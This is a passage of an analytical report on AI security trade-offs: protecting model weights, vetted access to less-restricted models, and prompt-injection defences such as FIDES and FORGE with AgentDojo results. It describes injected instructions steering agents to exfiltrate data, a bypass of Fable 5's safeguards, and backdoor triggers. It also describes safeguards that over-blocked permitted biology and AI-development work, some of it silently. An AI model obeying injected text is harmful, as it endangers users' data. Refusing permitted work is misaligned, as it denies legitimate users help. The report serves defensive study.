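| Wang and colleagues, July 2026 | One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests per second | 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, June 2026 | One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% |
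| Asad and Grunseid, June 2026 | One B200, modified software | Qwen2.5-72B, ten combinations of prompt and answer length | Median 1.2%, worst 6.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, June 2026 | Four B200s, modified software | MiniMax-M2.7, long answers | About 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid, June 2026 | Eight B200s, modified software | MiniMax-M2.7, long answers | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid, June 2026 | Eight B200s | Training two models of 41 and 43 billion parameters | 10–13% |

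Most of the variation comes from software. In confidential mode, each command from the processor to a GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer. In one test, the software sent about 185 commands for every step of text generation, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5 and cut output by a third. Bundling the commands removes most of the delay. With several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them also slows the connection by 10 to 18 percent, which is why training slows down more than answering questions does.

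Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which, judging by its name, may have an interest in low figures, but they report the high ones too. An operator with standard software should probably plan for losses closer to those of Wang and colleagues, who advise reserving 15 to 25 percent extra capacity. For a training run that would normally need $100 million of computing, a loss of 10 to 13 percent adds roughly $10 million to $15 million. That estimate assumes that the result for eight GPUs also holds for thousands, but Asad and Grunseid did not test training across several machines. To prevent leaks, confidential mode also switches off some of the tools engineers use to find slow code.

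None of the three studies tested whether the protection works. According to Thiergart and colleagues, vendors do not claim that their commercial products withstand physical attacks on the hardware. The chip has to work on unencrypted data at some point, so they want tamper protection for its computing cores and memory. They also say that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, which include the B200, rely on the main processor's secure area to keep other software out of the GPU's memory, so a flaw in the processor could expose the weights. An insider might also copy the weights out by combining several permitted operations, and current products have no mechanism to prevent this.

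### RAND's five security levels

RAND grouped these and many other measures into five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic, widely available security |
| SL2 | Professionals making untargeted or moderate-effort attacks | All copies of the weights on a few monitored systems |
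| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Interfaces that make copying harder; approval by several people |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking groups | Limits on outgoing data enforced by hardware; confidential computing |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone |

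The lower levels mostly require applying good practice thoroughly. When it published the report, RAND said its main recommendations were not widely implemented but were feasible within a year. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls for the third level that a company can introduce in six to 12 months.

At SL4 and above, RAND expected companies to sacrifice significantly more productivity and convenience. A company at this level can no longer trust general-purpose hardware or software at critical points, and may have to rearrange its data centres. The experts disagreed most about these measures. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

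RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes Thiergart and colleagues, wants leading laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Their draft requires shielded buildings with no wireless devices, cameras or video calls in the secure areas. Only people who have passed the strictest of five levels of vetting may enter without an escort. The group is unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

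Much of this work has to start early, because chip makers need years to add security features and a finished data centre may be impossible to convert. Edouard Harris, co-author of a 2025 study of data-centre security, warned in TIME's *Exclusive Report* that dozens of sites could become "stranded assets". Nevo estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that building full-scale SL5 data centres would take tens of billions of dollars and government support. That is a large sum even for an industry that, according to TIME, is investing hundreds of billions in American data centres.

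An isolated network also can't serve customers over the internet. This matters less for the kind of laboratory the task force mainly has in mind, which uses its best model for its own research. But a company that earns its money from a public service couldn't sell access to the protected model under SL5 as drafted.

### How far the laboratories have got

Anthropic's 2025 protections were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. That year, the company also removed sophisticated insiders from the standard the protections had to meet. The standard does cover corporate espionage teams, and a post on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, disputes that the company meets it.

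According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in an August 2026 risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders or state-backed hackers using advanced techniques. Anthropic added that no leading developer had reached the necessary level of security.

In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at SL3 or slightly below. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not confirm the story. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the Financial Times that neither had fully reached SL3. In ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), OpenAI calls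 model security one of its main priorities and says it uses several layers of protection, but does not name a level.

If these assessments are right, the best-known laboratories have not completed a set of controls that RAND thinks a company can introduce within a year. Competition is one likely reason. Nevo argues that a company that invests heavily in security falls behind rivals that do not, and would suffer only a fraction of the harm if a foreign state stole its model. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic now considers some of its earlier commitments sensible only if other companies match them. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that Anthropic's 2026 policy recommends SL4 for the whole industry.

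Anthropic has described some of the trade-offs involved in protecting its weights. The Israeli news site ynet quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, moved dozens of employees to security work and strictly limited use of its development computers. In May 2026, Anthropic also postponed part of its long-term security research by four and a half months so that staff could work on more immediate security improvements, most of which it hopes to finish by July 2027. It doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years.

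### What outsiders lose

Researchers who study how a model works internally need the numbers it computes at each layer as well as its answers. A model with 80 layers and a hidden dimension of 8,192 produces about 655,000 of these numbers per token. At two bytes each, that is 1.3 megabytes per token, or 1.3 gigabytes for a 1,000-token conversation. If outgoing data were limited to one megabit per second, sending the data for that conversation would take almost three hours.

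The researcher could analyse the data inside the secure area, but the draft SL5 standard allows only tested and signed code there. Outsiders would also have to pass vetting or accept an escort. The resulting delays may matter more than the price of computing to a university group that wants to try many small variations of an experiment. The group can study an open model instead, but the results may not apply to the closed one.

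An auditor with black-box access can test whether a model answers dangerous questions, but is unlikely to find a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase. If the phrase is three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁵ possibilities, which would take about 2.7 million years to try at a million tests a day. With the weights, the auditor could do better than guess by using gradients to search for the phrase or by looking for unusual internal signals, though neither method is certain to work.

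Developers can give auditors this access without letting the weights leave the building. ProtoThema reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, supports letting independent evaluators into companies' internal systems to examine the models and their safeguards. The developer has to provide staff, computers and supervision for these visits, and each visitor is another person who might steal something. Attestation could help with a narrower problem by showing an auditor that the model under test is the one customers use.

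Businesses lose control over where a model runs and how long they can use it. A hospital that must keep patient records on its own computers cannot use a model that exists only on a provider's servers. A company that has fine-tuned a hosted model loses its work when the provider retires the base model, as is happening to OpenAI's customers. If they had the weights, they could keep using the same version for as long as they had hardware to run it.

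In principle, confidential computing would let a provider install a closed model on a hospital's own machines while keeping the weights unreadable. But the hospital would possess the hardware, and commercial products do not protect against physical attacks. The provider would need to trust the hospital and its security staff, or give it only a less valuable model.

### The case for open weights

Public weights solve most of these problems. Researchers can inspect the model, auditors can repeat each other's tests, and a business can adapt the model without asking permission or worrying that the provider will change its prices. Users have to pay for hardware and monitor for misuse themselves, which may be expensive for a small company.

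Research on defences also depends on open models, and outsiders would know much less about how to protect weights if every developer had kept its own secret. Carlini and colleagues used open models to check their method for stealing a model's final layer. Rinberg and colleagues tested their defence against weight theft on models from Meta and Alibaba whose weights anyone can download. The measurements of how much confidential computing slows down Mistral, Qwen and MiniMax models also depended on open weights.

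The main argument against publishing weights is that publication cannot be undone. A provider can repair or withdraw a hosted model, but it can't recall published copies or stop people from removing their safety training. RAND accepts that there is no point in guarding copies of a model that is already public, but says the decision to publish should depend on whether the model's risks justify controlling access. By that test, a developer could reasonably release a small model that sorts customer emails but should withhold one that could help someone make a biological weapon.

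A developer could also keep its newest model closed and publish an older one whose abilities are no longer exceptional. This would give researchers and businesses much of what they want, but it would also give attackers a model closely related to the current one to practise on. The prompt injections that Labunets and colleagues developed on older Gemini models usually worked on a newer one too.

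## Who bears the cost when a model is offered only to vetted users?

A company that hosts its own model can set different rules for different customers, which is impossible once the weights are public. This is useful when the same request could come from a criminal or from someone trying to stop one. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems and report how they did it, need the same attack code as real intruders. Safeguards that block such code hinder the testers, and intruders sometimes bypass the safeguards anyway. Some providers therefore sell a heavily guarded version of a model to everyone and offer a less guarded one to vetted customers.

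Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products, released on November 9, that share the same model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which costs the same. Unlike Fable's classifiers, vetting is a non-AI mitigation, because people use written rules to decide who may work with fewer classifiers.

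### Why it helps to know who is asking

Suppose a share *p* of all requests for a certain kind of attack code is malicious. Answering a legitimate request is worth *B*, and answering a malicious one does harm *H*. Answering all of them is worthwhile only when

(1 − *p*)*B* > *pH*

Suppose, for illustration, that *B* is $100 and *H* is $100,000. If one request in 100 is malicious, the average request brings a benefit of $99 and a harm of $1,000, so the provider should refuse. If vetting lowers the malicious share to one in 10,000, while the model and the wording of the requests stay the same, the average benefit is about $100 and the average harm is $10, so the provider should answer.

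A classifier usually has only the wording of a request to work from. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The company calls this a safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for any earlier model.

### From staged release to vetted access

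In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, starting with the smallest version and holding back the largest for nine months. This gave researchers time to look for misuse, but anyone could copy each version once it was out. Toby Shevlane's 2022 paper *Structured Access* proposed a more lasting form of control, in which developers keep the model and let people use it through an interface that limits what they can do with it.

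In April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave an early model, Mythos Preview, to organisations that secure important software. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says the aim was to give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers had similar models. Only about 40 organisations had access at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* reported that about 200 had access by June and that the new ones came from 15 countries.

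### Who qualifies

Security professionals now apply for access through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which has three levels. All three include Mythos 5.2 as well as the cheaper Opus and Sonnet models.

| Level | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming that a flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
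| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing attack code | Organisations only | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations only | 25 | None |

Individuals have to show government ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations have to give their legal name, address and registration number, and describe their security work. For Red Team Access, a testing firm with a recognised accreditation needs no further proof of its expertise. A smaller firm without accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, employ at least two certified testers and supply a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every new application for Specialized Access.

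Applicants with good paperwork can still be turned down, because Anthropic also considers whether their country's laws could force them to hand over access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Biologists apply to a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers Mythos with safeguards adjusted for professional research.

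OpenAI's equivalent for security work is Daybreak Trusted Access, which has two levels, Blue and Red. Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI says that Blue reduces refusals on some models, including GPT-6 Sol, but that customers need Red to get fewer refusals on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model, requires Red and a further approval. Google announced a smaller scheme in April 2025, offering Sec-Gemini v1, an experimental security model, to selected organisations and professionals for research.

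In April 2026, Axios contrasted OpenAI's broad access with Anthropic's restrictive approach. For individuals, the positions have since partly reversed. Anthropic lets independent researchers approved for Defense Access use its strongest model with relaxed safeguards, while OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on its strongest models for independent researchers approved for Blue.

### What legitimate users lose

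When Fable's safeguards flag a request, a weaker model usually answers it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5. Developers using the API have to set up this switch themselves. Opus 4.8 was already available in June, so a security analyst who pays for a model released in November may get answers from one that is at least five months older.

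Biologists lost the most at first. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, including everyday questions about symptoms and lab results, because harmful and useful biology are hard to tell apart. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Waiting for better safeguards would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months, so Anthropic released it to other users first and left biologists with a weaker model.

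An update in August cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85 percent in Anthropic's tests. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, and the company conceded that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. By September, three months after Fable 5 came out, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in its life sciences programme but had not opened enrolment to scientists generally.

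Security workers saw a similar improvement. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* said users of its coding agent, Claude Code, could expect about 60 percent fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of that drop came from Anthropic's decision to let Fable search for software flaws, though Fable still wouldn't write code to exploit them. For Fable 5.2, Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports a further drop of about 55 percent in unnecessary blocks, based on Anthropic's early testing.

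These percentages compare each version with the one before it, so they don't show what share of harmless requests the safeguards still block. If Fable 5 wrongly blocked 1,000 requests a day and Fable 5.2 wrongly blocks 200, that is a large improvement, but an outsider can't tell whether those 200 are out of 1,000 harmless requests or a million.

Benchmark scores give a better idea of the loss, because Fable and Mythos differ only in their safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent, so even ordinary programming tasks can trigger the safeguards often enough to matter. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a gap of only 0.7 points between the 5.2 versions on a test of scientific work. That gap could easily be chance, because the standard error was at least 3.5 points when Anthropic ran the same test on earlier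 models. Neither test measures what a full-time penetration tester loses, which is probably much more.

In June, users objected when they learned that Fable 5 limited its help with developing advanced language models without telling them. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03 percent of traffic (Fortune, 2026), but that average could hide a heavy burden on a few people. If all the affected requests came from 0.1 percent of customers, and they used the model as much as everyone else, the limits would affect 30 percent of their requests. Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limits visible. That lets researchers know when to switch to another model, but it doesn't get them the help they asked for.

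OpenAI has published less about the effects of its safeguards. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers", but gives no figures. OpenAI offers the less restricted service only to selected institutions that have service agreements with it, so an independent biologist has no institution to apply through.

### Waiting, paperwork and staff

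Anthropic says reviews for Red Team Access are taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand, but it doesn't say how much longer. An applicant who qualifies for a lower level can use it in the meantime. This helps a firm that needs to analyse malware, but not one that has promised a client a penetration test next week. Customers who use Mythos through a cloud company such as Amazon or Google wait about five more business days after approval.

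The provider pays for reviewers, but applicants lose working time while they wait for approval. In a hypothetical case where a review takes three hours of staff time and a firm's ten testers each lose an hour a day during a wait of ten working days, the firm loses 100 hours. Hiring enough reviewers to halve the wait would save the firm 50 hours, far more than the three hours spent on the review, but the provider has little financial reason to do so unless customers threaten to leave.

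Approved customers take on more work too. Defense Access already requires multi-factor authentication and new access keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, it requires phishing-resistant authentication and no longer permits long-lived keys. The higher levels add background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. A large bank probably has these already, but a five-person testing firm may have to buy them. Administrators count towards the user limits for the higher levels, and if a company using Anthropic's developer console exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it removes someone.

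By default, Anthropic also stores requests from everyone in the programme to look for misuse, but some security firms have promised their clients that nobody else will see their code. Anthropic exempts some customers whose existing agreements bar it from retaining their data, and is developing a system that would keep the records in the customer's own cloud storage.

Neither company has published what vetting costs it. The nearest available figure is for staffing: Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before Fable 5's release by moving people from other teams. They worked on the safeguards themselves, so the figure is a poor guide to the cost of reviewing applications. Mythos costs the same as Fable, so Anthropic doesn't recover the expense through a higher price per token. It also hasn't said how much revenue it loses by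 rejecting applicants. Some rejected applicants will still pay for Fable, so the loss is smaller than the value of the rejected contracts.

### When access disappears overnight

On June 12, 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos on June 26, and Fable returned on July 1.

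Most customers lost a model for 19 days because of an order that applied only to foreigners. If Anthropic had already verified its users' nationality, it could have kept serving Americans, but every customer would have had to go through an identity check. The damage was probably limited because companies had had only three days to build on the new models. A similar order against a model that hospitals or banks had relied on for a year would be much more disruptive.

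Organisations outside the US waited longer for Mythos. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September, it was still available only to a set of US organisations, and the company was working with the government to add others.

### Stolen accounts, large firms and rival models

A vetted account is more valuable to a criminal than an ordinary one because it has fewer safeguards. Replacing keys every seven days limits how long a stolen key works, and user limits make it harder to resell access on a large scale. But Anthropic relies on organisations to confirm that they meet some requirements themselves, such as background checks. A dishonest employee of an approved firm also passes every check at sign-in. Stored requests may help Anthropic catch such a person, though possibly after the damage is done. Each added security requirement also makes it harder for small firms to qualify.

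Another objection is that AI companies now decide which defenders get the best tools, a point Axios made in the headline *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Large firms have accreditations, lawyers and existing contracts to help them qualify, while attackers can still target small firms that failed to qualify. Anthropic's answer is to give customers the model's results without giving them access to the model itself. Its Claude Security product uses Mythos to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs, but customers can't instruct Mythos to write an attack. Other security companies are building Mythos into their products in the same way.

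This helps a hospital that wants its software repaired, but not an independent researcher who needs to direct the model step by step to explore an unusual kind of flaw. Claude Security was also limited to customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan when Mythos was added in August. Anthropic set aside $35 million in Claude credits for open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. Someone still has to check the suggested repairs, and the credits don't pay for a volunteer's time.

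In the inequality above, *H* should include only harm that the attacker could not have done without this model. If a freely available rival would write the same code, refusing prevents almost no harm, and honest users still lose *B*. The June episode came close to this. The government acted after researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws. Anthropic found that less capable models, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. It still trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' method more than 99 percent of the time, and acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

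Anthropic replies that the method exposed only routine defensive work and none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. That is a fair defence of restricting the most advanced abilities, but it also implies that the extra refusals prevented little harm. The company has begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for judging how serious a bypass is. One proposed criterion is how much the bypass lets a user do beyond what other tools already allow, which would make it easier to leave minor cases alone.

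The advantage of a restricted model can also fade quickly. On one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7 percent in September. Opus 5.5, a cheaper model that was available by early October, scored 67.6 percent with its safeguards switched off. If providers keep restricting the same abilities as cheaper models acquire them, more professionals will need vetting with each release. Providers can avoid some of this vetting by lifting restrictions on abilities that have become common, as Anthropic did when it allowed Fable to search for software flaws.

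## How much usefulness does an agent lose when untrusted data cannot steer its actions?

Vetting an agent's users doesn't prevent prompt injection, because the injected instructions come from someone else. An accredited penetration tester can still ask an agent to summarise a web page that contains a stranger's instructions. The model receives the request and the page as one stream of tokens, so training can't guarantee that it will ignore those instructions. Developers can instead limit what the agent may do after reading untrusted text, but this also prevents some useful work, because many tasks require an agent to act on what it reads.

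### Three powers that an agent should not combine

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can use the untrusted content to tell such an agent to fetch the data and send it out. For example, a connector for the code-hosting site GitHub let agents open private code, publish proposed changes and read problem reports that anyone could file. An agent can also leak data just by loading an image from the attacker's web address or showing the user a link. Companies have usually fixed such leaks in their own products by blocking the route out, but these fixes don't protect users who connect tools from several companies.

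Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an agent at most two of three similar powers in one session, until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injections. Its version of the third power is broader, covering changes such as deleting a file as well as communication.

The rule excludes some of the most obvious uses of an agent. Meta's example is an email assistant that reads new messages from various senders, looks through old ones for context and sends replies, which requires all three powers. An agent that compares hotel websites and then books a room with the user's card also breaks the rule. An agent may still summarise an inbox if it can't send or change anything, or use internal files to write to customers if no outsider can add to those files. A developer can check the rule by looking at a list of the agent's tools, but the rule prohibits the assistant from answering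 harmless emails as well as malicious ones.

### Labels and policies

Information-flow control checks individual actions instead of banning a combination of powers. Software labels each piece of data and uses the labels to decide whether to allow an action. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which an integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label marks it as public or secret. A more precise confidentiality label lists the people who may read the data.

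Combined data takes the stricter label. With ⊔ as the symbol for combining, the rule is

trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted

public ⊔ secret = secret

When data with different lists of permitted readers is combined, only people on both lists may read the result, so {A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {B, C}. The software can't determine which parts of the text a model has received so far influenced its answer, so it treats whatever the model writes as a combination of all that text.

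Two policies use these labels. The trusted action policy permits an action only if the agent decided on it in a trusted context. The permitted flow policy permits an agent to send data only if every recipient may read it. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) apply the trusted action policy to tools with serious consequences, such as payments. A tool that sends data out needs to satisfy only one of the two, and harmless tools need to satisfy neither.

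Suppose Ana's agent can use her mailbox and her company's files. Ana, Ben and Carla may read a budget file that only employees can edit, so its label is (trusted; Ana, Ben, Carla). Dan, an outside supplier, emails Ana about a delivery. His email gets the label (untrusted; Ana, Dan). When the agent reads the email, the agent's context, which began as trusted and public, takes the same label. Ana then asks the agent to send the budget to Ben. Her request is trusted, but the model reads it together with Dan's email, so the context stays untrusted.

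| What the agent tries to do | Trusted action | Permitted flow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attach the unchanged file to a blank email to Ben | Fails, because Dan's email is in the context | Passes, because Ben may read the file | Sent |
| Read the file and write Ben a summary | Fails | Fails, because only Ana may read both the file and Dan's email | Blocked |
| Send the file to Dan because of a hidden instruction in his email | Fails | Fails, because Dan may not read the file | Blocked |
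| Send the file to Dan at Ana's request, in a new session | Passes | Fails | Sent |

The policies stop Dan from stealing the budget, whatever he writes in his email. They also stop Ana from sending Ben a summary, even if Dan's email is harmless. In a new session, they let her send the budget to Dan, because no outsider can have influenced the decision and the software treats her request as intentional.

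Labels don't prevent every leak. If an agent contacts a public service only when a secret file contains a certain answer, an observer can learn that answer from the contact alone. Costa and colleagues decided not to block such leaks, because they would have had to forbid almost every publicly visible action after an agent had read a secret.

### How FIDES hides untrusted text

With these rules alone, an agent loses most of its abilities as soon as it opens an email from outside. FIDES, a system Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, delays this loss by hiding the email from the planner, the model that chooses the agent's actions. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the context, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.

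Suppose a user asks the agent to forward the three latest emails to a colleague. The planner calls the email tool, which returns a variable name such as "read_emails_0" instead of the emails themselves. The planner then calls the messaging tool to send the variable's contents. Because the email text never enters the planner's context, the context stays trusted and the message passes the trusted action policy.

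If the user wants a summary instead, the planner calls a second, isolated model to read the variable. This model has no tools, and FIDES stores its answer in another variable, which the planner can send without reading. A malicious email can still spoil the summary, for instance with an instruction to leave it empty, but it can't change the recipient.

Some tasks require the planner to know what an email says, such as creating a calendar entry if any email requests a meeting. FIDES can restrict the isolated model's answer to yes or no and show the planner only that. A single yes or no is too short to contain an instruction, so a policy can reasonably let the agent continue. A second query then puts the date and participants into a variable for the calendar tool. An attacker could still get an unwanted meeting into the calendar, but could not make the agent send a file.

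This doesn't help if the user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list that outsiders can edit. The planner has to read the list to know what to do, which makes its context untrusted. Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if the same sequence of actions would complete it whatever the hidden text says. All other tasks are data dependent, and a strict policy has to block many of them even when nobody is attacking.

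### What FIDES costs on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues measured the loss on AgentDojo, a test suite with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack messaging environments. It also includes attacks planted in the text that tools return. The table gives task completion rates without attacks for agents using GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

| Environment | Data-dependent tasks | Ordinary agent, no policy | Ordinary agent with policy | FIDES with policy |
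|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 5% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent without a policy, after removing cases that AgentDojo had misjudged. With a policy, no attack succeeded against any agent. Hiding text without checking actions did not stop every attack, since 21 succeeded against FIDES when the policy was off.

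Compared with the unprotected agent, FIDES lost about 46 points each on banking and Slack tasks, many of which are data dependent, and 16 points on office tasks. Many of the banking failures were intended. Users asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but the agent could no longer make a payment after reading an untrusted file, because the labels can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one.

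Few travel tasks are data dependent, but travel still lost 29 points because GPT-4o often used the variables incorrectly. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 percent of travel tasks instead of 41 percent under the same policy. Better models can therefore recover some of the lost usefulness without weakening the protection, but they can't recover tasks that the policy is meant to block.

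Across all 97 tasks, these figures work out to about 82 percent for the unprotected agent and 52 percent for FIDES. Kolluri and colleagues similarly put the loss for early systems of this type at up to 30 percent. They consider the comparison unfair because a task counts as failed if the protected agent would have needed a person's approval, while the unprotected agent acts as if a person had approved everything. Their own agent, Prudentia, plans its work to need fewer approvals.

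Attacks also make an unprotected agent less useful, because an agent diverted from its task may not finish it. In the office environment, FIDES completed 64.0 percent of tasks under attack, and the unprotected agent completed 62.8 percent. In banking, the unprotected agent still completed more tasks under attack, 84.0 percent compared with 56.9 percent for FIDES.

### A more precise policy

A policy based on where each part of an action came from can block less. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, software that records which messages, documents and tool results may have influenced each of an agent's actions. Before an action takes effect, FORGE checks this history against written rules. One rule blocks an email to an outsider if both an untrusted document and a sensitive file may have influenced it.

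Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to compare two policies on AgentDojo. The FIDES policy rejects consequential actions from an untrusted context. Their own provenance policy checks whether the user asked for the action's effect and whether details such as the recipient come from an acceptable source. It could in principle let Ana's agent send Ben the summary, because Ana requested it and named him herself.

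All the agents in the table used GPT-4o and AgentDojo's built-in defence, which repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. This defence is an AI mitigation because it only helps if the model follows the reminder. The tool filter uses a model to choose the necessary tools based on the user's request, and ordinary software disables the rest.

| Protection | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
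|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in defence alone | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Built-in defence and tool filter | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| Built-in defence and provenance policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |
| Built-in defence and FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |

The two FORGE policies were about equally secure, since the difference in successful attacks was no larger than the normal variation between runs. AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful even though FORGE blocked the harmful action. Without those cases, the attack success rates were 0.2 percent for the provenance policy and 0.3 percent for the FIDES policy. The remaining successes involved the agent's final written answer, which FORGE did not check.

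The agent completed 29 percentage points more of the tasks with the provenance policy than with the FIDES policy, but the provenance policy requires more preparation. Someone has to write rules for individual actions and their details before the agent starts work, and FORGE can't correct a rule that permits something unsafe. Palumbo and colleagues don't report how long the rules took to write. Blocked actions also slow the agent down, because it has to try something else. The average run took 5.9 seconds with the built-in defence alone, 7.7 with the provenance policy and 10.2 with the FIDES policy.

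Whether this loss is acceptable depends on how often attacks occur and how much damage they do, as in Raff and colleagues' cost model. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 tasks contain an attack. Adding the provenance policy would prevent about 13 successful attacks and cause about 2,100 more tasks to fail. The policy would be worthwhile if a successful attack cost more than about 160 times as much as a failed task. For the FIDES policy, the threshold is about 370 times. An attack on an agent that can transfer a company's savings could easily exceed either threshold, but an attack on an agent that only posts messages to colleagues might not.

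These thresholds are probably too high, because the attacks in the test did not adapt to the defence. Kolluri and colleagues cite a study in which adaptive attackers defeated a combination of two training-based defences every time. If attacks always beat the built-in defence and the provenance policy still stopped all but 0.9 percent of them, the threshold would fall from 160 to about 21.

### Why the percentages do not line up

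In FORGE's test, the agent with the FIDES policy completed 33 percent of tasks, while FIDES itself completed about 52 percent in Microsoft's test. Both tests used GPT-4o and AgentDojo. But FORGE ran the policy on AgentDojo's own agent, apparently without FIDES's variables, so any untrusted text the agent read went straight into its context. Its result is more comparable to that of Microsoft's ordinary agent with the policy added, which completed about 41 percent. The 33 percent therefore reflects the policy without the feature designed to reduce the loss of usefulness.

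Which data is labeled untrusted also affects the result. Costa and colleagues labeled a type of data untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack targeted it, which made every email body untrusted. A company that trusted its internal mail would block fewer tasks, but an attacker who took over an employee's account could then give the agent orders.

Other studies used different models, attacks or settings. CaMeL, a 2025 Google DeepMind system in which the agent writes a program before it reads any outside text, completed about 35 percent of AgentDojo tasks in its original test. It completed 30.9 percent in a later study that used Gemini 2.5 Flash and cut retries from ten to three to save computing. The unprotected agent completed 61.9 percent in that study, so subtracting CaMeL's result from the 83.7 percent in FORGE's test would greatly exaggerate the loss. Newer models have replaced GPT-4o,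 o1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and may handle variables and plans better.

AgentDojo may also contain too few data-dependent tasks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, point out that most test suites use tasks that the user's request fully specifies. Real agents often have to follow a configuration file or choose their next step based on what they find. A defence that ignores outside text therefore looks more useful in these tests than it would be in practice. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences on their own suite of data-dependent tasks. None combined high security, usefulness and speed, and some needed up to three times as much computing as an unprotected agent.

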